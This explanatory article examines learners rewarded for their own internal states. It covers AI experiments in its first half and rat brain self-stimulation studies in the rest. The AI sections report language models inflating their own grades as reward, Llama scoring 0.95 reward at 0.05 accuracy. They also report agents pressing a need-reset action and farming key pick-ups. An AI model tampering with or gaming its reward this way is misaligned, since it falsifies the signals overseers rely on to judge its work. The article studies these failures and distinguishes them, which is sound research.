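# What happens when a learning system is rewarded for its own internal states

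## What it means to reward a system for its own internal state

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score called the reward. A learning rule then makes the behaviour more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. The reward usually depends on an outcome in the world, such as winning a game or adding up a sum correctly. An internal reward depends on the learner's own internal state, either through a reading of that state or through a direct change to it. In the oldest case, reported by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. People with implanted electrodes have done much the same, and since 2025 researchers have trained language models with rewards calculated from the models' own activity or confidence.

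A learner rewarded for its own internal state might pursue that state at the expense of everything else, lose interest in its surroundings, or go on doing useful work. The evidence comes from rats, patients, proofs and neural networks, and their differences are easy to miss without some vocabulary.

### How a reward changes a learner

The learner's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. In a rat, it is whatever turns hunger and the sight of a lever into a movement. In a language model, it is a mapping from a prompt to a probability for every possible response, as in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026). The model's weights are the network's stored numbers, which stay the same between conversations unless training changes them. Its activations are the numbers the network computes, using the weights, while it processes a particular input. Activations are the closest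 thing a language model has to a momentary internal state.

Training works on the weights. In REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, the model samples a response, something scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models with a common version of it, in which the adjustment is essentially

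new θ = θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for the response the model gave, π(y | x) for the probability of that response, and r for the reward. The baseline b is a running average of recent rewards, so a reward counts as good only if it is higher than usual. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to adjust the weights to make y more probable, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

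A toy policy has two possible replies, A and B, and a single weight. The probability of A is the logistic function of that weight, which starts at 0, so A and B are equally likely at first. If the policy gives reply A and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5, with a learning rate α of 1, the weight moves to 0.25 and the probability of A rises from 50% to about 56%. A reward of 0 would have lowered it to about 44%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this calculation as finding which parameters contributed to an action and whether to make that action more or less likely in future.

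The formula has no term for where r came from, so a reward for a correct sum changes the weights in the same way as an equal reward computed from the model's own activations.

Receiving a reward differs from representing one. A learner receives a reward when the learning rule uses the number to change the learner, and represents a reward when its internal state carries information about the number, such as how large it will be. In the loop above, r goes into the weight update and not into the prompt, so a model can receive many rewards without representing any of them. A model can also represent a reward without receiving one. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to extract reward-like signals from the activations of language models, including a small added component that Anthropic trained to predict whether a model could answer a question correctly.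 A model may carry a forecast of that sort when nobody is training it.

People disagree about how far a system that receives reward comes to want it. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward builds habits of computation in a network. On this view, reward for picking up trash builds routines for recognising and seeking trash, and the trained agent will not come to value the reward signal above all else. The essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays the objection that agents trained with a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. Behaviour alone will rarely settle this, since a habit built by reward can look just like a plan to get reward. But the learning update alone is enough to get a learner stuck on an internal reward, even if the learner has no plan to get it.

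### Rewards from the world and rewards from the learner

An ordinary reward has the form r = f(outcome), while an internal reward has the form r = f(internal state). *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, calling a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes considers almost every reward function in the technical literature behaviorist, with curiosity rewards as one exception, but says the human brain relies heavily on non-behaviorist rewards. For example, someone may realize an hour late that a confusing remark was a compliment and feel pleasure then, although nothing outside them has changed.

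When a learner doing arithmetic is rewarded for the outcome, r = f(outcome), it has to get the sum right, but when it is rewarded for its internal state, r = f(internal state), it only has to be in a state that usually accompanies getting the sum right. The designer is betting that this correlation will hold.

Rewarding an agent for its internal state can stop encouraging useful behavior once the agent can change that state directly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) put a simulated agent in a small grid of rooms, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three internal "needs": to see new views, to pick something up, and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that rises over time (in most versions) and drops when the matching event occurs. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and its internal reward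 at each step is the fall in that total. Every need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The reward depends only on the needs, but as long as only events in the rooms can lower them, the agent has to act in the rooms to get it. Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to zero. An agent that takes this action at the start of an episode immediately gets a reward of 0.75 without picking up the key.

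It also matters whose internal state determines the reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. Here the network is a frozen language model that judges the answers. Training changes only the model that writes the answers, so for that model the reward is still r = f(outcome), where the outcome is the text of the answer.

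### Three arrangements

Experiments on internal reward fall into three arrangements, which the names read reward, self-steering and self-written reward will keep apart.

In a read reward, someone measures the learner's state and uses the measurement as r. The measuring device can be as simple as a logistic regression. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) had a language model repeat labelled sentences over many turns, averaged its activations at each turn, and fitted one to predict which of two labels applied, such as positive or negative sentiment, from that average. It used eighty sentences to fit this probe and twenty to test it. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a model updated with that number as r would be training on a measurement of itself. The paper instead gives the model its scores as text in the conversation, where they inform the model but don't change its weights.

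Self-steering lets a model change its own internal state. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave two Qwen3 models tools to apply and clear 40 steering vectors, with names such as "focused", "melancholic" and "caffeine". A steering vector is a pattern added to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Text processed under steering leaves a trace in the model's cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation, and later steps can draw on that trace. Steering does not change the model's weights. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran a related test in which a model could apply or remove steering toward positive or negative states.

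A reward is self-written when the learner's own action sets the reward signal and the signal changes the learner. Examples include the rat with an electrode, Metoyer's agent with its reset action, and one of Africa and Ting's training conditions, in which a language model answered a question, graded its own answer, and received the grade as its reward.

| Arrangement | Who sets the state | Who reads it | Does lasting learning follow? |
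|---|---|---|---|
| Read reward (a model trained on a probe) | The network, in the course of answering | A probe that the experimenters built | Yes, each update changes the weights |
| Self-steering (UK AISI's Qwen3 models) | The model, by calling a tool | Later steps of the same conversation; nothing computes a reward | No, the effect ends with the context |
| Self-written reward (a rat with a lever, Metoyer's agent) | The learner, by pressing | The learner's own reward system or reward formula | Yes |

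### Why a result in one arrangement may not hold in another

Berg and Kaiser present their tool test as bearing on "a simple form of wireheading". The model they tested, OLMo-2-32B, regularly removed negative steering but did not give itself positive steering more often than when no steering was in place. This doesn't establish that such a model is safe from what happened to the rat. When a rat brushes the lever by accident, the stimulation makes the next press more likely, whereas a language model that calls a steering tool starts the next conversation from identical weights. The test shows the preferences of an existing policy, but not how a few thousand reinforced tool calls would change it.

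Frequent self-steering would be weak evidence in the opposite direction, because a model chooses a tool partly by its name. UK AISI therefore ran a placebo arm in which the tools did nothing, and the models still often wrote as though intoxicated.

The rat is an equally poor guide to read rewards. It can press its lever at any moment with a single movement, whereas a language model in probe training can only answer prompts, and its score rises only if training leads it to answers, or ways of computing them, that the probe rates higher. Africa and Ting give three conditions under which manipulating a measurement wins out over honest work: the agent can influence the measurement, the influence stays available, and the manipulated reward exceeds the honest one over a sustained period. A strong enough electrode meets all three by construction. Whether a probe does depends on how easily training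 can shift the activations without improving the answers, which has to be tested for each probe. The conditions don't apply to self-steering, because it involves no reward to compare.

### What an observer would measure

Nobody can observe craving or boredom in a neural network, and we can only infer them in a rat. But an observer can record how much reward the learner gets, how well it does the intended task, how often it acts on the reward signal or its measurement, and how active it is overall. The task score has to be independent of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it a rule of ordinary engineering practice to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

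Wireheading here means that the learner obtains reward by acting on the signal or its measurement instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Its signs are high reward, frequent action on the signal, and a task score that falls or never rises. Africa and Ting found that when Llama-3.1-8B's own grades set its reward on a summarisation task, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Decoupling is the point at which the internal reward keeps rising but useful behaviour no longer increases with it.

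Disengagement is a loss of interest in tasks, needs or surroundings once an internal reward is available. An observer would see fewer tasks attempted, less food eaten, or emptier replies. The learner need not keep pressing for the reward, and may stop once its state is satisfied. The forum question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* describes a hypothetical advanced AI that "bricks" itself this way. Disengagement is easy to confuse with incapacity. In early runs, UK AISI's models often dosed themselves so heavily that they could no longer call the tool that cleared the effects, and a task score would not distinguish that from indifference.

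Continued work means that the independent task score holds steady or improves while the internal reward is available.

A learner can wirehead and still do its task. Africa and Ting's other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Metoyer's experiment is harder to interpret. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time over the last tenth of training, and called an agent a "tamperer" if it pressed the reset at least once per episode. With the reset available, 2 of 80 runs solved the door-and-key task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer calls this wireheading, but the policies stayed close to random choice among seven actions, and a purely random policy would press the reset about 90 times in a full episode of 640 steps. The best solutions Metoyer found by search also pressed it once or twice, and they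 still reached the goal. A press count is therefore weak evidence of wireheading unless one compares it with chance and considers the task score too.

### Wireheading and ordinary reward hacking

In ordinary reward hacking, the learner exploits a badly specified reward without tampering with the measurement. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The clutter reading is correct, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. By contrast, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, imagine a cleaning agent that finds the memory address holding its reward and writes in the highest possible value, so the number no longer measures anything.

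A workable test is whether the measurement is still accurate after the learner has acted. Majha and colleagues list the places where it can become inaccurate: the reward signal itself, the function that computes it, the observations that feed the function, and the agent's beliefs, if the reward depends on those. A robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing dirt has interfered with its observations. An agent also does this if it uses a "delusion box", a hypothetical device from the theoretical literature that lets an agent write its own sensory input.

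Metoyer's rooms allow both reward hacking and wireheading. The agent can wirehead by pressing the reset. It can also repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need. Metoyer calls this farming and classes it as reward hacking, since the pick-ups are real and the needs respond as designed.

Researchers define wireheading differently. Africa and Ting treat it as a subset of reward hacking, whereas Majha and colleagues conjecture that wireheading and exploiting a flawed reward are the only two ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reserves "wireheading" and "reward tampering" for direct manipulation of the reward channel. The difference in remedies matters more than the labels. Africa and Ting point out that a hacked reward calls for a better specification,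 while wireheading requires a design that prevents the agent from getting control of the signal. For example, rewording the clutter rule would not stop a robot from editing its own memory.

Read rewards make the accuracy test harder to apply because training changes the same network that contains the state being measured. Suppose a model is trained on a probe for honesty and its score rises. The model may have become more honest, or its activations may have shifted so that the probe now gives high scores to dishonest answers as well. Such a shift spoils the measurement and counts as wireheading, even though the probe itself is unchanged. Similarly, when Metoyer's agent presses the reset, the formula stays the same but its inputs no longer track what they used to.

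## Animals that stimulate their own brains

In self-stimulation experiments, an animal operates a device that stimulates a reward area of its own brain. These experiments are the source of the popular belief that an animal with control over its own reward will press the lever until it starves. They support part of that belief, but how much a rat neglects its other needs depends on where the electrode is, how long the session lasts, what a press requires of the rat and what else the rat can do.

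### The discovery

James Olds and Peter Milner set out to explore a part of the midbrain involved in sleep, not to find a reward system, according to Olds's own account of their work at McGill University, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. A group at Yale had just found sites where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever had triggered the current, and Olds and Milner wanted to know whether animals would seek stimulation at other sites. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds put a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. The rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst. Tests followed in a Skinner box, a chamber where an animal can use a lever to deliver something to itself.

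In their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner reported that rats would continually press a lever to receive a brief electrical pulse in the septal area, a region of the forebrain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they inferred that the stimulation was rewarding or reinforcing in itself, because it alone kept the rats pressing and did so about as well as natural rewards. This was a claim about behaviour, and the talk of pleasure came at first from elsewhere. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, traces the phrase "pleasure area" to a 1954 press report and finds similar language in a scientific article by Olds two years later. Lever pressing doesn't show whether a rat enjoys the stimulation or only wants more of it.

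The location of the first electrode was also less certain than many retellings imply. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022), nobody verified it definitively, though an X-ray suggested that the tip lay in or near the septal area.

### Pressing rates and electrode sites

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) described a method in which a rat stepped on a pedal to receive a current of 5 to 100 microamperes for at most half a second. Holding the pedal down brought nothing more, so the rat had to let go and press again. A reward's contingency is the rule stating what a learner must do to receive it. Under this contingency, a rat seeking prolonged stimulation had to press thousands of times, so a high press count does not necessarily indicate frenzy.

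Olds also counted presses when the pedal delivered no current. Rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the only opening in the box. After that they pressed it five times an hour or less. Rats with a rewarding electrode pressed 200 times or more in the first hour. When the electrode was at one of the best sites, a single accidental press was enough to start a rat looking for more stimulation. It sniffed in the corners and handled whatever was in its way until it hit the pedal again. After two or three presses it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second.

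In an early survey of 76 sites in the midbrain and forebrain, rats worked for electrical stimulation at 36, avoided it at 11, and did neither at the other 29. Among the rewarding sites, Olds reported rates of self-stimulation that differed by a factor of 35.

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum (midbrain), near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | around 5,000 |
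| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |

Later mapping found especially vigorous pressing along the medial forebrain bundle, a mixed bundle of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus between the base of the forebrain and the hindbrain. Olds's experiments with different currents suggest why the density of reward cells at a site should matter. A stronger current reaches cells farther from the electrode's tip. At some sites each increase made the rat press faster, presumably because it recruited more reward cells. In part of the septal area, pressing jumped to about 500 an hour at a low current and rose no further as the current increased, as if only a thin ring of cells around the tip affected motivation.

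### Why the rats rarely had enough

Rats that could use the pedal for an hour a day usually pressed it at a steady pace for the whole hour, for as many days or months as Olds tested them. When Olds left the pedal working for 48 hours, one rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

Forebrain electrodes gave a different result. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region that made self-stimulation famous, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had only an hour a day, but made only about 1,000 presses in total when it had 24 hours. Olds took this for genuine satiation. Short sessions could therefore greatly overstate the hourly rate over longer ones.

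Conover and Shizgal tested whether hypothalamic stimulation, like food, loses its appeal as the stomach fills. In work that Shizgal reviews, they let large amounts of sugar solution build up in rats' guts. The solution became much less attractive, and for some rats unpleasant, but the value of the stimulation fell much less or not at all. When they depleted rats of sodium in a companion experiment with Woodside, salt solution became far more attractive, but the value of the stimulation did not change. Shizgal concludes that the electrode's signal enters the brain's valuation circuit after the point where the body's needs adjust the value of a taste, so a full stomach can weaken the signal from sugar but not the one from the electrode.

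Metoyer's simulated agent intervened one step earlier than the rat, by resetting its needs. A second press immediately after the first would therefore give it no reward, because its needs would not yet have risen again. The rat's electrode delivers the full reward every time. Whether a learner is sated by an internal reward may thus depend on whether it controls the need or the signal that normally follows it.

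Hunger and hormone levels still affected self-stimulation at some sites. Olds found that a rat with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus pressed for a weak current three times as often when hungry as when full. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus worked for stimulation when its testosterone was high and not at all when it was low. These results led Olds to suspect that food and sex had separate reward systems.

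### Priming and extinction

A recent stimulation makes a rat work harder for the next one, an effect known as priming. In the typical case that Shizgal describes, a rat waits behind a barrier at the start of a six-foot runway with a lever at the far end. A free burst of current makes the rat alert, and it tries to climb the barrier. When the barrier opens, the rat sprints to the lever. If the experimenter then disconnects the lever, the rat gives up within a few trials, and sniffs at the slot where the barrier was, lies down and yawns, even though the free bursts at the start continue.

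The free burst therefore makes the rat run faster only while it expects more current at the other end. *Runway performance of rats for brain-stimulation or food reward*, a study of eight rats, reports that free stimulation and food deprivation both made rats run faster towards a stimulation reward, and that water deprivation did so to a lesser extent. Running speed changed in one step after a change in hunger or free stimulation. When the experimenters changed the reward itself, speed shifted gradually over many trials, as one would expect of learning.

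Priming can also reverse a choice between stimulation and a bodily need. In two experiments that Shizgal reviews, thirsty rats chose current over water shortly after a free burst of current, but chose water without the burst. In the starvation story, a rat that is already pressing the lever gets a new burst every second or so, so priming may be biasing its choice towards the lever.

Rats can remember overnight where they received stimulation and go straight back to it without a new pulse to prompt them. Olds had rats run a maze for stimulation on four successive days, and the first run of each day came before they had received any current that day. That run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. This is evidence that rats have a lasting interest in the current and don't act only on the after-effects of the last pulse, even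 though the behaviour shows quick extinction, meaning that it soon dies away once the reward stops.

### Do rats press until they starve?

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, trace the phenomenon to work that Olds published in 1958, in which rats with hypothalamic electrodes stimulated themselves to exhaustion and neglected other bodily needs. In 1965 Spies had hungry rats choose between stimulation and food, one choice at a time. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation even during prolonged food deprivation, but those with electrodes elsewhere did not. In the same year Routtenberg and Lindy reported that rats free to respond for either reward starved themselves. According to Shizgal's summary, these rats gave up their only chance to eat that day.

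The timetable is the important detail. Rossi and Stutz tested sixteen rats in a small box with two levers on opposite walls. One lever delivered a 300-millisecond train of current, and the other delivered water in the first part of the study and food pellets in the second. The rats could get the water or food only during a daily 30-minute session. Rossi and Stutz first trained the rats to earn their water or food with the current switched off, then let both levers work for four days. They called a rat a self-depriver if its pressing for water or food stayed below half its earlier rate on all four days and did not increase over that time.

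Eight of the sixteen rats met this standard, almost entirely neglecting the water. The same eight later neglected food too, while the other eight kept pressing for both. In seven of the self-deprivers the electrode was squarely in the medial forebrain bundle, and in the eighth it was in the ventral tegmental area, where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the other eight had an electrode in the bundle. The self-deprivers had also pressed faster for current before it had to compete with water or food. Rossi and Stutz argue that the current excites more reward fibres in a tightly packed bundle, which makes the reward stronger. They admit that their design cannot separate the effects of reward strength and electrode location.

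Half is also probably an overestimate of how common the behaviour would be, because Rossi and Stutz had dropped six other animals that pressed for current fewer than 50 times in ten minutes. They had also set the current for each remaining rat at the level that produced the fastest pressing.

#### Lost appetite or a better offer

A rat might stop eating because the current removes its hunger. Spies proposed a similar explanation, that the electrode might activate the brain's signal that food has arrived and so suppress hunger without food. Routtenberg and Lindy suggested that the stimulation altered temperature, blood sugar and movement in ways that reduce eating. If either explanation is right, the rat resembles Metoyer's agent, which could remove its needs without meeting them.

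Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording on tape when each rat stimulated itself during the competition. Later they switched off the current lever and played the tape back, so that the rat received the same pattern of stimulation without pressing for it. If the current itself suppressed hunger or thirst, the rat should again have neglected its food and water. But playback caused no significant fall in pressing for either, and the self-deprivers pressed for food somewhat more than they had during the preceding recovery period. The current didn't take away their appetite, and they neglected food and water only when they had to be at the other lever to get the current.

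Olds had already found one forebrain site where a rat stimulated itself over 1,000 times an hour and where the same stimulation, delivered by the experimenter, increased eating by almost half. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of the brain for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight while the current was still on. The study presents this as refuting the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. This overstates the result, because the experimenters controlled the current and no rat had to leave a lever to eat. The result does show that weeks of stimulation need not ruin a rat's health, and it agrees with the playback test.

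#### What the half-hour session does

Suppose a rat needs 20 minutes to eat its daily food. If it has one 30-minute session a day, eating takes up two-thirds of the time it could spend stimulating its brain. If both levers worked around the clock, eating would take up about 1.4% of that time.

This arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that the rat will eat. If it always prefers another pulse to another pellet, it will keep pressing however long the day is. But over a long day the rat gets hungrier and more tired, and once it stops pressing for a while, the priming from its last pulse can wear off. With continuous access, the food is still there when that happens. In the short session, the rat stops when the experimenter ends the test and takes away both the current and the food, leaving it with no lever and nothing to eat for the next 23 and a half hours.

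Rats with well-placed electrodes will pass up nearly all their food or water for days if the only time they can get it is also the only time they can get the current. This finding gives the popular story some basis, but it can't establish that a rat will ignore a full dish day and night until it dies, because the dish was taken away for most of the day. Rossi and Stutz's rats did not die from choosing the current. After four days of choosing between it and water, they had two weeks of free food and water, then went through the whole procedure again with food.

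The evidence on longer access is thinner. The rat that pressed for 26 hours in Olds's 48-hour test eventually slept, so the current did not override every need indefinitely. But Olds's record of that run includes only presses, not meals. Testing the popular story would require leaving both food and current available for weeks and recording how much the animals ate, slept and weighed.

### Pain as a price

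Olds tested how much pain rats would endure to stimulate their own brains. He used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds increased the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured much stronger shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating. Olds judged that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

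The comparison shows that stimulation can be worth more to a rat than a meal is after one day without food. It doesn't show that the rats had stopped responding to punishment, because the experiment measured the shock level at which they gave up. Hungrier rats might have accepted stronger shocks for food.

### Stimulating particular cells

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, so for decades researchers could not tell exactly which cells made the stimulation rewarding. Optogenetics has made this easier to determine. Researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and implant an optical fibre, and the animal presses a lever for pulses of light that activate only those neurons. Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi (2024), in *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)*, credit Witten and colleagues with the first such result, in 2011, for dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental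 area. Many laboratories have since repeated it. Mice press more as the frequency of the light pulses rises, and cocaine makes them press more for weak stimulation.

Animals will also work to activate neurons other than dopamine neurons. Song and colleagues list similar results for neurons that release glutamate or serotonin. Not all dopamine neurons have this effect. Those projecting mainly to the core of the nucleus accumbens, an area in the forebrain, supported self-stimulation, while a group projecting to its outer shell did not.

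Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) argue in *Dopamine and Beyond* that triggering dopamine neurons explains at most part of why the rats of the 1950s stimulated their own brains. The fibres that carry most of the reward signal from an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle conduct quickly and have an insulating sheath, whereas dopamine fibres in rodents are thin, slow and bare. An older theory held that the fast fibres worked by exciting dopamine neurons further along.

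To test that theory, researchers varied both the strength of the stimulation and the work a rat had to do for it. A drug might make weaker stimulation as effective as before, or it might make the rat work harder for stimulation of a given strength. When rats worked for light that stimulated their dopamine neurons, a drug that blocks the reuptake of dopamine did both. But in four studies of electrical stimulation, drugs that alter dopamine signalling did not make weaker stimulation as effective as before in 27 of 32 rats. If the electrical signal had to pass through the dopamine neurons, such drugs should have affected both kinds of stimulation in the same way. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore propose two separate routes that meet only near the point where the brain decides what to pursue. Animals can come to press just as vigorously by either route, so researchers cannot tell from an animal's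 behaviour which part of the reward system it has taken over.

### Few alternatives and cheap presses

A bare box exaggerates the pull of the lever in a way that a simple formula makes clear. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed that an animal divides its time in proportion to what each activity pays. If S is the payoff from stimulation and E is the payoff from everything else in the cage, such as grooming, exploring and resting, the share of time spent on stimulation is

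S / (S + E)

When the reward from stimulation (S) is 9 and the reward from everything else in the cage (E) is 1, the rat spends 90% of its time at the lever. If the rat has more to do in the cage and E rises to 9, that share falls to 50%, although the stimulation is as rewarding as before. Shizgal notes that this rule breaks down for food when the test box is the animal's only source of food, but it still holds for brain stimulation available only there.

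A good alternative can draw animals away from stimulating their own brains, but only if the stimulation is weak enough. Conover and Shizgal let rats choose between sugar solution and an electrical current to the brain. The rats gave up a weak current for the sugar, although they would work fairly hard for that current when sugar wasn't available. Once the current was strong enough, they chose it every time.

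The lever in most of these experiments also demanded little effort, since one press delivered one pulse. Shizgal cites a 1981 comparison by Hursh and Natelson of how rats respond when each reward takes more presses. When the test box was their only source of food, rats pressed more and largely kept up their food intake, but they obtained much less stimulation when it required more presses. A rat that abandons its food when one press delivers a pulse may therefore go back to eating if each pulse takes many presses, even with the electrode in the same place.

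Shizgal suggests that rats treat the two rewards differently because the current signals that something good has happened but not what it was. Food and water are poor substitutes for each other, since dry pellets don't relieve thirst. Yet Green and Rachlin found that rats traded either one for stimulation about as readily as they traded stimulation at one lever for stimulation at another.

The choice tests can show that a rat prefers a particular current to food or water at a particular amount of effort, and the playback test can rule out a simple loss of appetite. Neither can show how much a rat would neglect in a richer setting. Rossi and Stutz's half-hour test took place in a box measuring 30 by 20 centimetres, with little in it besides two levers. A rat with a nest, companions and somewhere to explore would have more reasons to leave the lever.

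## Brain stimulation as payment for useful work

An experimenter can also use a rewarding electrode to train a rat to do useful work. The current still acts directly on the rat's brain, but the rat receives it only after doing something the experimenter has chosen, such as turning left at a junction. The reward therefore depends on an outcome, as in r = f(outcome). Rats rewarded this way have worked steadily for an hour at a time, and in one comparison their choices were more consistent when the reward was current than when it was sugar.

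### Decisions paid in current or in sugar

In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), McMurray, Conway and Roitman tested eighteen male rats with electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle. Thirteen chose between two strengths of stimulation and later between two numbers of sugar pellets. The other five chose between stimulation and pellets.

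To make the two rewards comparable, the researchers first measured how fast each rat pressed for stimulation at fifteen pulse frequencies between 28 and 141 hertz. For each rat, they then chose the frequency at which stimulation just became rewarding, the one that produced 95% of the rat's top pressing rate, three evenly spaced frequencies between those two, and one higher frequency. This gave six sizes of electrical reward to compare with one to six pellets.

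In each trial, a light came on and the rat poked its nose into a hole to make two levers appear. Pressing either lever delivered half a second of stimulation at that lever's frequency, and the next trial began five seconds later. The rat first had 20 trials with one lever at a time, to learn what each gave, and then 100 free choices. The researchers then swapped the levers' rewards and repeated the block. The pellet version had half as many trials because rats get full. For that version, the researchers kept the rats at about 90% of their normal weight so that they would work for food.

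When rewarded with brain stimulation, the rats chose the higher frequency more often than chance at every difference in frequency tested, and their preference strengthened as the difference grew. In every comparison, they completed on average more than 85% of the free choices available. When rewarded with sugar pellets, they clearly preferred two to one but showed no reliable preference for four over three or five over four. They also completed fewer trials when each trial gave more pellets.

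Pellets and current differed most in their effects over a session. The preference for the larger reward stayed above chance throughout with current, but with pellets it was consistently above chance only in the first tenth of the session. The rats also soon slowed down with pellets. McMurray and colleagues report these changes as F statistics, which compare the variation between periods with the variation expected from noise. For pellets, F was 25.3 for preference and 112.1 for the number of trials completed. They describe performance for current as stable, but their table gives F values of 5.8 and 6.3 for the same two measures, both statistically significant. So the rats' behaviour changed over time with current too, though the evidence is much weaker. F also depends on the number of animals, so these figures can't show how many times larger the decline was with pellets.

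McMurray and colleagues explain the difference mainly by satiety. As a rat fills up on pellets, it has less reason to work or to care which lever gives more, whereas stimulation never makes it full. The order of the tasks could also explain the difference, since every rat did the stimulation task first and the pellet task weeks later. The researchers also point out that a rat may show no preference between three pellets and four because it values them equally, even if it can tell them apart.

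"Accurate" in this study means choosing the larger reward. The experiment shows that rats carefully track how much brain stimulation they receive, but it has no measure of task performance independent of that reward.

The five rats that chose between the two rewards took pellets on well over half the trials, and their preference for pellets tended to grow as the session went on. They did not prefer the current even at the strongest frequency offered. McMurray and colleagues suggest that the electrodes may have been too far to the side to produce self-starvation, or that sugar competes better than the plain chow used in older studies. They also cite a 1981 paper by Frank, Pritchard and Stutz, whose title reports that rats that neglected food during limited access did not neglect it when access was continuous.

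### Gambling for current

Researchers can also attach risk, delay or effort to the stimulation. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* (Tedford, Holtz and colleagues, 2014) describes a task in which one lever always delivers a small electrical reward and the other delivers a large one only some of the time. In one version, the small reward was strong enough to produce 60% of a rat's top pressing rate, and the large one 90%. As the odds of the large reward fell, the rats chose it less often.

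The researchers used the task to study pramipexole, a drug for Parkinson's disease that has led some patients to gamble. They gave it twice a day for 13 days to 11 rats with brain damage resembling early Parkinson's disease and 10 rats without the damage. Both groups became more willing to choose the large reward when its odds were poor, although two rats in each group barely changed. In a related task, rats chose between a small reward for little effort and a large one for more effort. The antidepressant mirtazapine made them choose the easier option more often.

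Tedford and colleagues rewarded rats with brain stimulation instead of food, partly because hunger alters the brain systems that govern impulsive choice. Rats rewarded with stimulation do not have to be hungry, and researchers can test them several times a day because the reward keeps its value.

Brain stimulation used as a reward can also support social behaviour. In the 2017 study *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*, mice wearing wireless stimulators learned to follow a rule that settled conflicts over a limited reward. Mice rewarded with stimulation also spent less time being aggressive towards each other than mice rewarded with food.

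### Rats steered by remote control

Rats have done their most varied work for brain stimulation outside the test box. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) showed that an operator could steer a freely moving rat by using brain stimulation as both instruction and reward. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the team fitted five rats with electrodes and electronic backpacks, hoping such animals might one day search collapsed buildings. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the work.

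Members of the team gave a fuller account in a patent application, *Method and Apparatus for Guiding Movement of a Freely Roaming Animal* (Chapin, Talwar and colleagues, 2003). Each rat had one pair of electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle and two more in the brain areas that register touch on the left and right whiskers. The operator could send a brief train of pulses to any of the three places from a laptop up to 500 metres away. Pulses in a whisker area felt like a touch on one side of the face and cued the rat to turn, while pulses in the medial forebrain bundle were the reward.

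Over ten training sessions in a figure-eight maze, the rats learned to run forward and turn correctly on cue for rewards. They earned between one reward every three seconds and three a second. The team then moved them to open ground without walls or fixed junctions, where all of them still ran forward and turned on cue. They averaged 0.3 metres a second and kept working for up to an hour, when the test ended.

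The reward also worked as a signal to go forward. Because of priming, a few pulses in front of a high step would get the rat to climb it. Harder obstacles generally took more pulses. On one course a rat climbed a vertical ladder, crossed a narrow ledge, went down a flight of steps and through a hoop, and descended a 70-degree ramp, for which it needed two rounds of rapid stimulation. The operators also guided rats through piles of concrete rubble and across brightly lit open areas, which rats normally avoid.

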